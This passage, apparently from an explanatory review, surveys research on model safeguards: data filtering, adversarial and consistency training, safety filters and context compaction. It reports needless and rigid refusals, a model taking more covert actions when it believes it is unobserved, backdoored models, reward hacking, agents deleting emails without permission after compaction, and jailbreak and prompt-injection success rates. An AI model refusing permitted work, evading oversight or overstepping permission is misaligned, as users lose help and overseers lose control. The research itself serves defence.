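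Teaching compliance can't be the whole explanation, though, because training on ordinary encyclopedia text can also undo a safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. The safeguard stopped working after a little further training on Wikipedia articles, which contain no instructions to follow.

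### Never having learned

*Deep Ignorance* mainly tests a different approach, keeping dangerous material out of pre-training so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler filter used a second program to review some of the flagged documents and restore those that looked harmless. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics but about as well on everything else.

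The effects of filtering also held up well under further training. The researchers trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering was harder to undo than safeguards added after pre-training, which earlier studies had usually undone within a few hundred steps. The Wikipedia training that defeated circuit breaking did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the removed topics at all.

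A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When a question came with the summary that contained its answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking was better at preventing this, because it interferes with how the model handles such material wherever it comes from. The two methods worked best together, but no combination held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

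In a newer study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to undo this kind of filtering in models that learn patterns in proteins instead of words. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and had little effect on other tasks. The loss was greater in larger models, mainly because unfiltered models improved with size much faster than filtered ones. On one test of predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models between the smallest size and the largest.

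Further training on the missing proteins closed the gap in language modeling, the models' basic task, within 1.4 billion tokens at every size, less than half a percent of the original training. Larger models needed more computing, but the cost was under $80 even for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could also undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Neither figure includes the cost of finding suitable training data. Most of the relevant protein data are public, but other dangerous material may be harder to collect. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and all the models had the same basic design.

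These models were learning about viral proteins for the first time, not recovering earlier knowledge. They learned quickly, probably because they had already learned so much about other proteins. Someone who has never drunk has no old habit to relapse into, but can still start drinking. Filtering likewise removes the risk of relapse without preventing new learning, so its protection depends on how hard the missing material is to find and learn.

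Filtering has worked less well for toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic and other harmful text before training. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested one team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to later fine-tuning.

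They suspect the difference depends on what the model has to learn. Facts about a pathogen are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of them. Being abusive or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model could pick up the tendency from all sorts of text. It may also need to see some bad behavior to learn what to avoid. This is still a hypothesis, but it matters for safeguards because a willingness to help with harmful requests is a tendency rather than a fact. If developers can't filter it out beforehand, they have to train the model to resist it, and the training has to work on prompts they didn't think to include.

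## Adversarial training and how far its protection carries over

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs that make it fail. It usually works against attacks like those used in training, but its protection against other attacks varies widely. One method from 2024 held the success rate of six kinds of attack below 7%. In a 2026 test, a newer kind of attack got a model trained with that method to give harmful answers to 94% of requests. Adversarially trained models also tend to refuse more harmless requests.

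### Finding the worst input, then training on it

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The first searches for the change to an input that makes the model fail worst. The second adjusts the model's weights so that it behaves well on the changed input. The search then repeats, because the adjusted model has different weak points.

Suppose developers want a model to answer "What is the capital of Australia?" correctly even when a user suggests a wrong answer. The search can add one sentence to the question, and it tries three candidates.

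| Added sentence | Probability that the model answers "Canberra" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "I think it's Sydney." | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| "My geography teacher says it's Sydney." | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| "Everyone knows it's Melbourne." | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The loss measures how badly the model did, calculated here as the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The search picks the sentence about the teacher because it has the highest loss. The second step then adjusts the weights to make "Canberra" more likely after that sentence. If the probability rises to 0.80, the loss falls to 0.22. In the next round, the sentence about Melbourne may have the highest loss, and the model would then be trained on that one.

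Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the standard formula for this procedure. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(M(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

M is the model and θ is its weights. For training example i, xᵢ is the input, yᵢ is the right answer, and δᵢ is the change to the input. L is the loss, and Σ adds up the losses over all the examples. The inner max finds the change to each input that increases the loss the most, and the outer min finds the weights that keep the total of these losses as low as possible.

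The last part of the formula limits the size of the change, ‖δᵢ‖, to ε. Without this limit, the search could turn the question into "What is the capital of Japan?", and the model would learn to answer "Canberra" to that too.

Similarly, a therapist could find out at every session which drink gives the patient the strongest urge, then use that drink for practice. The sum in the formula includes only the examples the developers have, and the search covers only changes close to each one. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this limited coverage is why adversarially trained models can still fail when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it.

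### Disturbing activations instead of text

Searching through text is slow, because nobody can change a word by a small amount and see whether the loss goes up a little. Activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads, don't have this problem. Latent adversarial training leaves the text alone and disturbs the activations. If two of them are 0.5 and −1.2, for example, the search might add 0.3 to one and −0.4 to the other, a disturbance of size 0.5. The formula changes in one place:

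min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the first part of the network, which turns the text into activations, and g is the rest.

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that nobody had found. A disturbance inside the network can produce a failure directly, even if the developers don't know which prompt would cause it. But some disturbances match no prompt a user could write, so part of the training may be wasted. The closest human parallel is probably the trial in which drinkers recalled bad experiences before exposure, so that they practiced in the mood that usually led them to drink.

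### What the 2024 experiments found

Casper and colleagues tested latent training and ordinary adversarial training on attacks that neither had included. For an image classifier tested with 18 kinds of attack, latent training brought a 68% larger improvement in a measure that combines accuracy on normal images with accuracy under attack. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, tested with attacks written by people, the advantage was only about 1%.

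Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the image classifier that went through it more vulnerable to the 18 new attacks.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for disturbances that pushed Llama 3 8B toward a particular harmful answer, then trained it to refuse despite them. This was a more specific goal than that of Casper and colleagues, who had looked for disturbances that pushed a model away from the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with plain refusal training, which uses the same kind of examples without disturbances.

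| Attack | Success before | After refusal training | After refusal training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another AI model keeps rewording the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| A program searches for words that trigger compliance (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| A program searches for a string of characters that does so (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
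| Many examples of compliance, plus such a string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The training included direct requests but none of the other attacks, so this is good evidence of transfer. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from latent training, because the researchers also disturbed the numbers that represent each word at the start of the network. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

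The method also took little compute. On Llama 2 7B, an older model, an approach that searched for attacks in text needed more than 700 times as many passes through the network and did better on only one measure.

Latent training also reduced relearning, but did not prevent it. Sheshadri and colleagues had models unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then trained them repeatedly on two examples of it. This retraining closed about 75% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original after ordinary unlearning, and about 60% after unlearning with latent training.

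### A newer attack

Hu and colleagues tested several of these methods against an attack from late 2025 that they call inpainting. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of only writing from left to right. The attacker supplies a harmful answer, and the diffusion model fills in prompts that might naturally have come before it. These prompts read more like ordinary language than strings of odd characters.

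The researchers also trained a model on prompts of this kind, with and without altering the numbers that represent words. The table gives each attack's success rate against Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. "Random variations" means sending randomly varied copies of a request until one works.

| Training | Searched-for string | Random variations | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
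| No extra training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Disturbing word representations | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Disturbances plus text attacks | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainting prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Inpainting prompts plus disturbances | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Only the model in the last row was trained on inpainting prompts. Its low rate in the inpainting column shows that its protection carries over to new requests using that attack, but not whether it carries over to a new kind of attack.

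The rows above it are more informative about transfer. Practice with disturbances almost eliminated the random variations but barely affected inpainting, while practice with inpainting prompts did the opposite. Because neither kind of practice carried over well to the other attack, the model needed both.

Studies use "unseen" to mean several things. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) tests models on 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data but use the same format of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model could pass by learning to recognize the format.

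### New languages and long conversations

There is much less evidence on whether protection carries over between languages. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model unlearn the Harry Potter books in English and then questioned it in Spanish. On a scale from 0 to 1, its familiarity with the books fell from 0.68 to 0.04 with ordinary unlearning, and to 0.01 with latent training added. The unlearning therefore carried over to Spanish with or without latent training. But the experiment tested knowledge rather than refusal, and Spanish is common in training data, so we can't infer that refusals would carry over to rarer languages.

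The most useful result for long conversations comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, which used 20-turn conversations where a user rejected every answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B began to write as if it were distressed, and an AI judge rated its frustration at 4.5 out of 10 on average. After the model was trained on such conversations, its frustration averaged 0.54 on math puzzles that were not in its training.

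But the same training raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone pushing for something dangerous. A patient who learns to sit calmly in a bar might likewise find it easier to go into one. The researchers ran this test on only one model, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

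### Safety filters and newly written prompts

Separate filters, which developers train on examples to label prompts as safe or unsafe, have the same transfer problem. A filter can fail while the main model still refuses, so results for filters don't directly measure a model's own safeguard.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The new prompts often put a harmful request in a business or research setting. The filters performed differently, as the results for three of them show.

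| Filter | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The two sets are not directly comparable because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through will therefore score higher on the public set. Llama Guard accepted 97% of all harmless prompts and caught 22% of harmful ones. Those two rates alone would give it about 51% on the public set and 27% on the new one, close to its actual scores, so its drop is weak evidence of how it handles new attacks.

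The same calculation for Qwen3Guard predicts a drop of only about three points, which leaves most of its 57-point drop unexplained. The filter caught at most 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts. Young suspects that its training data may have included the public prompts or others much like them. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young designed them around attacks that seemed likely to work.

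Granite Guardian's performance dropped the least between old and new prompts, but mainly because it did badly on both. It caught only half of all harmful prompts and misjudged a third of the harmless ones, so the small drop is not much of an advantage.

### Does more varied practice help?

Varied practice should help if a model otherwise learns to respond to the form of its training examples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* shows how this happens in an experiment that made a model unlearn the names of ten invented authors. The questions were all similar in form, such as asking for the full name of an author born in a given city on a given date, and the answers all began in much the same way.

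The model learned to suppress that wording more strongly than the names. When the researchers then trained it on questions about other authors that used the same wording, it stopped suppressing the wording, which also restored the forgotten names.

The wording had absorbed much of the suppression and so protected the names, much as place B protected the cue in the Rescorla-Wagner example.

The researchers' remedy was syntactic diversification, in which GPT-4o rephrased each question in several ways before the unlearning. The model then couldn't just suppress one phrasing and had to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning with the rephrased questions, the same retraining no longer recovered any names. The model also forgot faster, which did less damage to the rest of its knowledge. Its average score on the authors it was supposed to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16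 after unlearning with the original questions.

This resembles extinction in several contexts more than it resembles adversarial training, because the rephrased questions weren't chosen to make the model fail. It also worked better than the extra rooms did in the one experiment with heavy drinkers, though that experiment found no renewal for the extra rooms to prevent.

Hu and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better with more varied prompts. Inpainting attacks succeeded 54% of the time after training on one inpainting prompt for each harmful behavior, and 22% of the time after training on 16 different prompts for each.

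Those were the prompts that had worked best against the original model. When the researchers used the 16 that had worked worst, attacks succeeded 61% of the time, so 16 weak prompts gave less protection than a single strong one. Learning theory predicts this, because a cue that provokes no response leaves nothing to extinguish. The Danish aftercare trial may have had the same problem, because its videos hardly raised patients' urges.

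Hu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect better coverage to help. Suppose the loss on any prompt is at most M, and the generated prompts differ from real harmful ones by an average of d, on a scale where 0 means the same distribution and 1 means no overlap. Then the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within 2Md of the average for real ones. If M is 1 and d is 0.1, a model with an average loss of 0.05 in training could have an average loss of up to 0.25 in use. However, d can't be measured, because nobody knows the full range of harmful prompts people will write.

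Two other results suggest that variety isn't always necessary. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The researchers trained it on different sets of harmful examples.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Needless refusals on a test designed to provoke them |
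|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Searched-for strings only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Training on one kind of example worked about as well as training on all three. Perhaps the model could already recognize harmful requests in all three forms, and the defense only had to strengthen the model's response to them. If so, variety in the training examples matters most when the model has to learn what the examples have in common.

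*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains a model on abstract personality traits, without any harmful requests. It reports robustness comparable to that of latent adversarial training, using a thousandth as many examples. According to the paper, latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can make a model much less useful.

### Consistency training

Consistency training also teaches a model to ignore things that shouldn't matter, but it doesn't search for the worst case. Developers ask the model a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4", and record its answer. Then they add an irrelevant cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and train the model to give the same answer. For jailbreaks, the plain prompt is a harmful request that the model already refuses, and the cue is the role-play or other text wrapped around it.

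*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. The tests mixed jailbreaks from the training with new ones, so the results don't show how well the model resisted the new ones alone.

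The researchers also tried matching the model's activations, rather than its answers, on the two prompts. This reduced sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken opinion) about as well, but 52.2% of jailbreaks still worked on the first set.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* tested whether training against one problem helps with others. The figures are for Gemma 3 27B, and lower is better.

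| Trained against | Sycophancy, relative to the original model | Jailbreaks that worked | Frustration (0–10) | Extra compliance when the attacker starts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Surprisingly, training against jailbreaks did not help with jailbreaks, though it helped with everything else. Irpan and colleagues had earlier used the same basic method on the same model and cut the jailbreak success rate from 76.4% to 11.0% on requests from the same collection. The later team used different jailbreaks and a lighter form of fine-tuning, and either could explain the difference in results. This difference is a reason not to rely on a single good result.

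Another experiment in the same paper shows both the reach and the limits of this protection. A model that reads a list of harmless facts about Hitler's life may start to answer as Hitler. The researchers trained a model to answer as it would without the facts, and afterward it no longer took on any of the 43 other characters they tried. In those tests, the facts came before the question. When similar facts came after it, none of the consistency methods solved the problem.

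Consistency training can also spread a model's faults, because the model supplies its own training answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models to misbehave, then gave them several kinds of consistency training. Two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in 80% of runs. But every method reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs and made it worse in most. Irpan and colleagues avoided spreading faults by keeping only the examples in which the model had refused the plain request.

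### Recognizing the trigger, or the test

In the most troubling failure, adversarial training teaches a model when to misbehave. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behavior. The trigger was a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues note that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor by teaching the model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

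Suppose the model sometimes misbehaves when a prompt merely hints at the year. The search finds those prompts, and the training corrects the model's behavior on them. If the search never finds the exact trigger, the model can learn to misbehave only when the trigger is unmistakable. It then passes more tests than before but keeps the harmful behavior, which is one way a model can become conditionally misaligned.

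Casper and colleagues found a related problem in language models with backdoors. In some configurations, both ordinary and latent adversarial training on examples without the backdoor triggers made the models respond more strongly to those triggers.

Latent training did much better in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues. They trained five models with backdoors to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In one case, the score with the trigger present was −10.1 at first, −4.3 after ordinary training and 2.5 with latent training added. The model with latent training scored 4.0 without the trigger, so the backdoor still had some effect. The researchers also knew roughly what kind of behavior they were looking for, which developers may not.

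A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently in tests even without a planted trigger. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as withholding information from users, before it acted. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training transferred impressively, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In experiments that changed this awareness, models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were in a test and more when they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, just as a patient who is calm in the clinic may not stay calm in a bar.

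### Needless and rigid refusals

A model can resist every attack by refusing everything, so a good result on attacks means little without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. XSTest, a common test, measures this with safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

| Model and training | Harmless XSTest questions answered before | After |
|---|---|---|
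| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 66% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B, inpainting prompts plus disturbances | 66% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, inpainting prompts plus disturbances | 75% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, disturbances plus text attacks | 75% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistency training | 90% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B, consistency training | 93% | 93% |

The first four rows come from Hu and colleagues and the last two from Irpan and colleagues, whose version of the test had only 86 questions. On a second test, of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, the share Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The usual way to limit this problem is to include examples of harmless requests that the model should answer, but Irpan and colleagues included none.

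The measured rate of needless refusals also depends on which harmless requests the researchers try. In the 2024 experiment, Llama 3 8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after latent adversarial training. GPT-4 wrote those requests, with instructions to imitate the style of the harmful ones. Hu and colleagues found far more needless refusals with XSTest. Neither test is a fair sample of what people ask. An ordinary user would get needless refusals much less often than in XSTest, but a nurse asking about overdoses might get many.

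Besides refusing too much, a model can be rigid by sticking to a safe action after it has stopped being safe. For example, leaving other people's programs running is usually right, but not if one of them is ransomware encrypting a file server. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models 351 scenarios, with and without an update that made the originally safe choice harmful. When a model chose correctly at first, it kept that choice after the update 32.4% of the time on average. On everyday questions unrelated to safety, the figure was 15.1%.

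Results ranged from 16.2% for Qwen3 32B to 77.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the models had understood the update. Choi and Kwon examined 121 written answers in which models had failed, and ten of the 11 models acknowledged the new information every time. In 76% of the answers, the model rejected that type of action whatever the situation.

Filters can have the same weakness. Choi and Kwon wrote 24 scenarios in which an AI agent's usual safe action would lead to a disaster. Standard filters that checked only the action caught none of them. A checker that also examined the current situation caught all 24 and blocked no correct actions.

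Choi and Kwon didn't test whether adversarial or consistency training makes models more rigid. Either might, because both teach a model to give the same answer when the surrounding text changes. A model should keep its answer about the capital of Australia when the new text is a stranger's opinion, but it should change its answer when the new text is news that the server is under attack. To learn the difference, it would need practice with both kinds of text.

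## Restricting what a model sees in a conversation

Developers can remove risky text from a conversation instead of training a model to handle it. When a user has persuaded a model to give wrong answers, deleting the conversation restores its normal answers, while telling the model to ignore the conversation usually does not. But the model may need some of the deleted text. In several recent experiments, shortening a conversation removed the instructions that had kept an AI agent from doing something harmful.

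### Why a first refusal may not last

A model writes each reply as a likely continuation of its context, which includes its own earlier answers. Suppose a user asks for a medicine dose that only a doctor should set. At first the context contains little besides the request, and the model refuses but adds a few general remarks about how doctors choose a dose. The user asks for an example, then for one that fits their own body weight. By the sixth reply, the model is continuing a transcript in which it has already answered half the question. The model's weights haven't changed, but its input is now very unlike the short, single requests that most safety training uses.

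OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 statement that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and "can be less reliable in long interactions" (quoted in Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026, *Is Length Really A Liability?*).

### Safe answers under pressure

The first section described *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, in which an artificial user keeps pressing for harmful help. The study measured how far safety falls with depth, the number of messages from both sides after the opening request. Depth 11 is therefore the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its fifty-first. A second copy of the same model played the user, and a safety filter called Llama Guard 4 judged every reply.

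Up to depth 11, each side wrote two versions of every message, so one opening request branched into 2,048 conversations. The researchers did this ten times for each combination of model and request. For the longer test, they followed 2,500 separate conversations for each combination.

| Model | Request | Safe replies at depth 1 | At depth 11 | At depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
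| GPT-OSS 20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The researchers found one sign that accumulated context matters, but they warn that it may not be the only cause of the decline. Later in the conversations, the filter rated more of the user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. But a user can still pursue a harmful goal with a harmless-looking message such as "Can you add more detail?" The study used only two opening requests, so it can't show how common the decline is.

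### Length and content

Longer conversations don't always make a model worse. Neergaard and colleagues asked three small models 999 yes-or-no factual questions, either alone or at the end of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were procedural small talk, discussion of a related topic, vague talk about made-up terms, or an attempt to push the model toward the wrong answer.

Phi-4-mini became more accurate as conversations grew longer, whatever the earlier turns contained. DeepSeek 7B did too, except after misleading turns, where length made no clear difference. Qwen2.5 7B also improved with more small talk, but after longer misleading conversations it was less accurate and answered "I don't know" less often.

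The questions tested were factual, so results for refusals may differ. Still, the results suggest that a limit based only on length would remove a lot of harmless or even helpful text. The content of the earlier turns and the choice of model also matter.

### Safety filters and diluted text

Separate safety filters also do worse on long inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 filter setups on harmful passages placed inside harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length rose from 256 to 32,768 words, the average share of harmful passages the filters caught fell from 76% to 25%.

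Lengthening the input in that test also diluted the harmful passage. A 200-word passage makes up 78% of a 256-word input but only 0.6% of a 32,768-word one. To separate the effects of length and dilution, the researchers filled other inputs entirely with copies of the harmful passage. The share caught then fell only from 85% to 68% as length increased. Length alone therefore seems to account for about a third of the original drop, and dilution for most of the rest.

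Llama Guard 4, the judge in the long-conversation study, was among the filters that did badly, falling from 56% to 7% in diluted text. If it also did badly on long conversations, it may have missed unsafe replies late in them, and the true decline would be steeper than the table shows. But those conversations were full of harmful requests rather than encyclopedia articles, which could also have made it stricter.

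The remedy is to split a long input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each one, and flag the whole input if any piece looks harmful. On the longest inputs, this raised the average score of six filters from 40 to 79 out of 100, where the score combines catching harmful text with not flagging harmless text. The extra checks take more computing, and a filter could miss a request that is clearly harmful only when the pieces are read together.

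Shortening the input only helps if the harmful passage remains. Chen and colleagues found that the filters caught 48% of cases with the full input, 70% with just the harmful passage, and 24% with an equal amount of randomly chosen filler.

### Turn limits

A turn limit ends the conversation after a set number of replies, which stops a user from weakening the model's safeguards over dozens of turns. The long-conversation study did not test a turn limit, but its results suggest that a limit of six replies would have prevented the fall after depth 11. About half of the replies were already unsafe by then.

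Models can give unsafe replies even sooner in medical conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) followed 4,000 conversations in which users told a model that they planned to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26% at the first turn to 63% at the second, then fell to 53% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 54% had an unsafe one at the next turn. To prevent most of these failures, a limit would have to allow only one reply, which would rule out conversation.

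A short limit also interrupts people working on a long document or piece of code, and it doesn't stop a determined user from trying again in a new conversation.

Agents that work for hours can't stop after a few turns, so their developers mostly shorten the context instead. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that widely used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI summarize their work when the context window is nearly full, typically at 90% to 95%, and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. It is meant to make room, so its timing depends on how full the context window is rather than on how risky the conversation has become.

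### Fresh sessions

Starting a new session removes the earlier conversation from the model's context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared this with asking the model to disregard the conversation. In one example, a model correctly answered that toads are technically frogs, then changed its answer to agree with a user who insisted that they are different species. The user then told it to ignore the user's preference and answer from factual knowledge, but it repeated the wrong answer.

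The full experiment tested seven models on two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 combinations. Shnaidman counted a model as recovered only if its answers closely matched those it gave without pressure.

| What happened after the pressure | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user withdrew the claim, or the model was told to disregard it or check its answer | 2 or 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
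| The conversation was deleted | 14 of 14 |

The last result is almost guaranteed, because deletion gives the model nearly the same input as if the pressure had never happened. Partial deletion is a more informative test. The models recovered more as Shnaidman removed more of the pressure, but they returned to normal only when all of it was gone.

Adding trusted evidence about the question also worked, raising accuracy from 37% to 93% without deleting any of the conversation. But the evidence came from the test's answer key, which a real system rarely has.

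All of these tests concerned facts rather than refusals. A fresh session should also remove the influence of a half-finished harmful answer, unless the product stores memories between sessions. But starting over doesn't strengthen the safeguard, so the same pressure can work again.

Resets also make models less useful to ordinary users. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on real conversations and found that deleting all the history made answers much worse. Only 36% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

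### Dropping the model's earlier answers

A less strict restriction keeps the user's messages but removes the model's replies, so the model can't build on its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked for code that used one method of analyzing data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that applied only to the first method, which caused a bug. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote the code correctly.

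Across all the conversations, removing the model's replies slightly lowered the quality of later answers. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping everything, and used about an eighth of the text.

Removing a model's earlier replies from the conversation can help it a lot with problems that arrive in pieces. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 48 math problems one fact at a time. Without its earlier replies, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of them instead of 69%, and Mistral 7B solved 35% instead of 6%. Llama 4 Scout's increase from 85% to 96% was not statistically significant.

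Neither study measured safety, and dropping the model's earlier replies could strengthen or weaken its safeguards. It would remove partial concessions that may lead the model further into harmful answers, but it would also remove the model's earlier refusals while leaving all of the user's requests in place.

### Replacing history with a checked summary

A summary can keep the useful facts and leave out the pressure and the mistakes. Şenol tested this in 100-turn conversations where a model had to track something that changed, such as the stock in several warehouses. The model might learn of a delivery of 40 crates in one turn and have to say how many crates a warehouse now held in another.

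When all three models saw the full history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When they saw only the current question and an up-to-date summary, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%. By the end, the input with the summary was a few hundred tokens, compared with tens of thousands with the full history.

A separate program calculated the right totals and wrote these summaries, so they contained no errors. A summary written by the model itself would probably help less. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the old text and how much from supplying the right numbers.

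Developers can't easily wait for signs of trouble before intervening, because a model can become less accurate without becoming less consistent. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its replies to repeated versions of the same question became slightly more alike. A model that has settled on a wrong total can repeat it very consistently.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Agents also read text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. An email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which it worked on a GPT-4 agent 24% to 47% of the time.

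One defense against instructions hidden in an email is to split the agent in two. The first part reads the email but can't act, and it passes on only specific details, such as the amount and date of an invoice. The second part chooses the actions without seeing the email, so the hidden instructions don't reach it. An attacker can still put a false amount in the invoice, though.

This separation also blocks useful requests. If a colleague writes that a meeting has moved and asks for a new train ticket, an agent that accepts only amounts and dates can't act on the request. Developers can allow more kinds of information through, but each one gives an attacker another way to manipulate the agent.

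Labeling outside text as untrusted is easier, but the model still reads all of it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested such labels on agents after a summary had deleted a company rule. The agents broke the rule 43% of the time with labels and 40% without them. A label can't restore a deleted rule, so this result doesn't show how well labels protect against untrusted text.

### When the safety instruction disappears too

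Restricting context backfires mainly when it removes helpful information along with the harmful. Similarly, someone who clears a drinker's kitchen of alcohol might also throw away the list of coping skills on the refrigerator.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing while the full conversation was in its context. After the conversation was compacted into a summary and the agent received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

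The researchers then inserted instructions into other long conversations and tested several ways of shortening the conversations. On average, only 17% of the instructions remained. Keeping just the five most recent turns preserved none, since the instruction was usually at the start.

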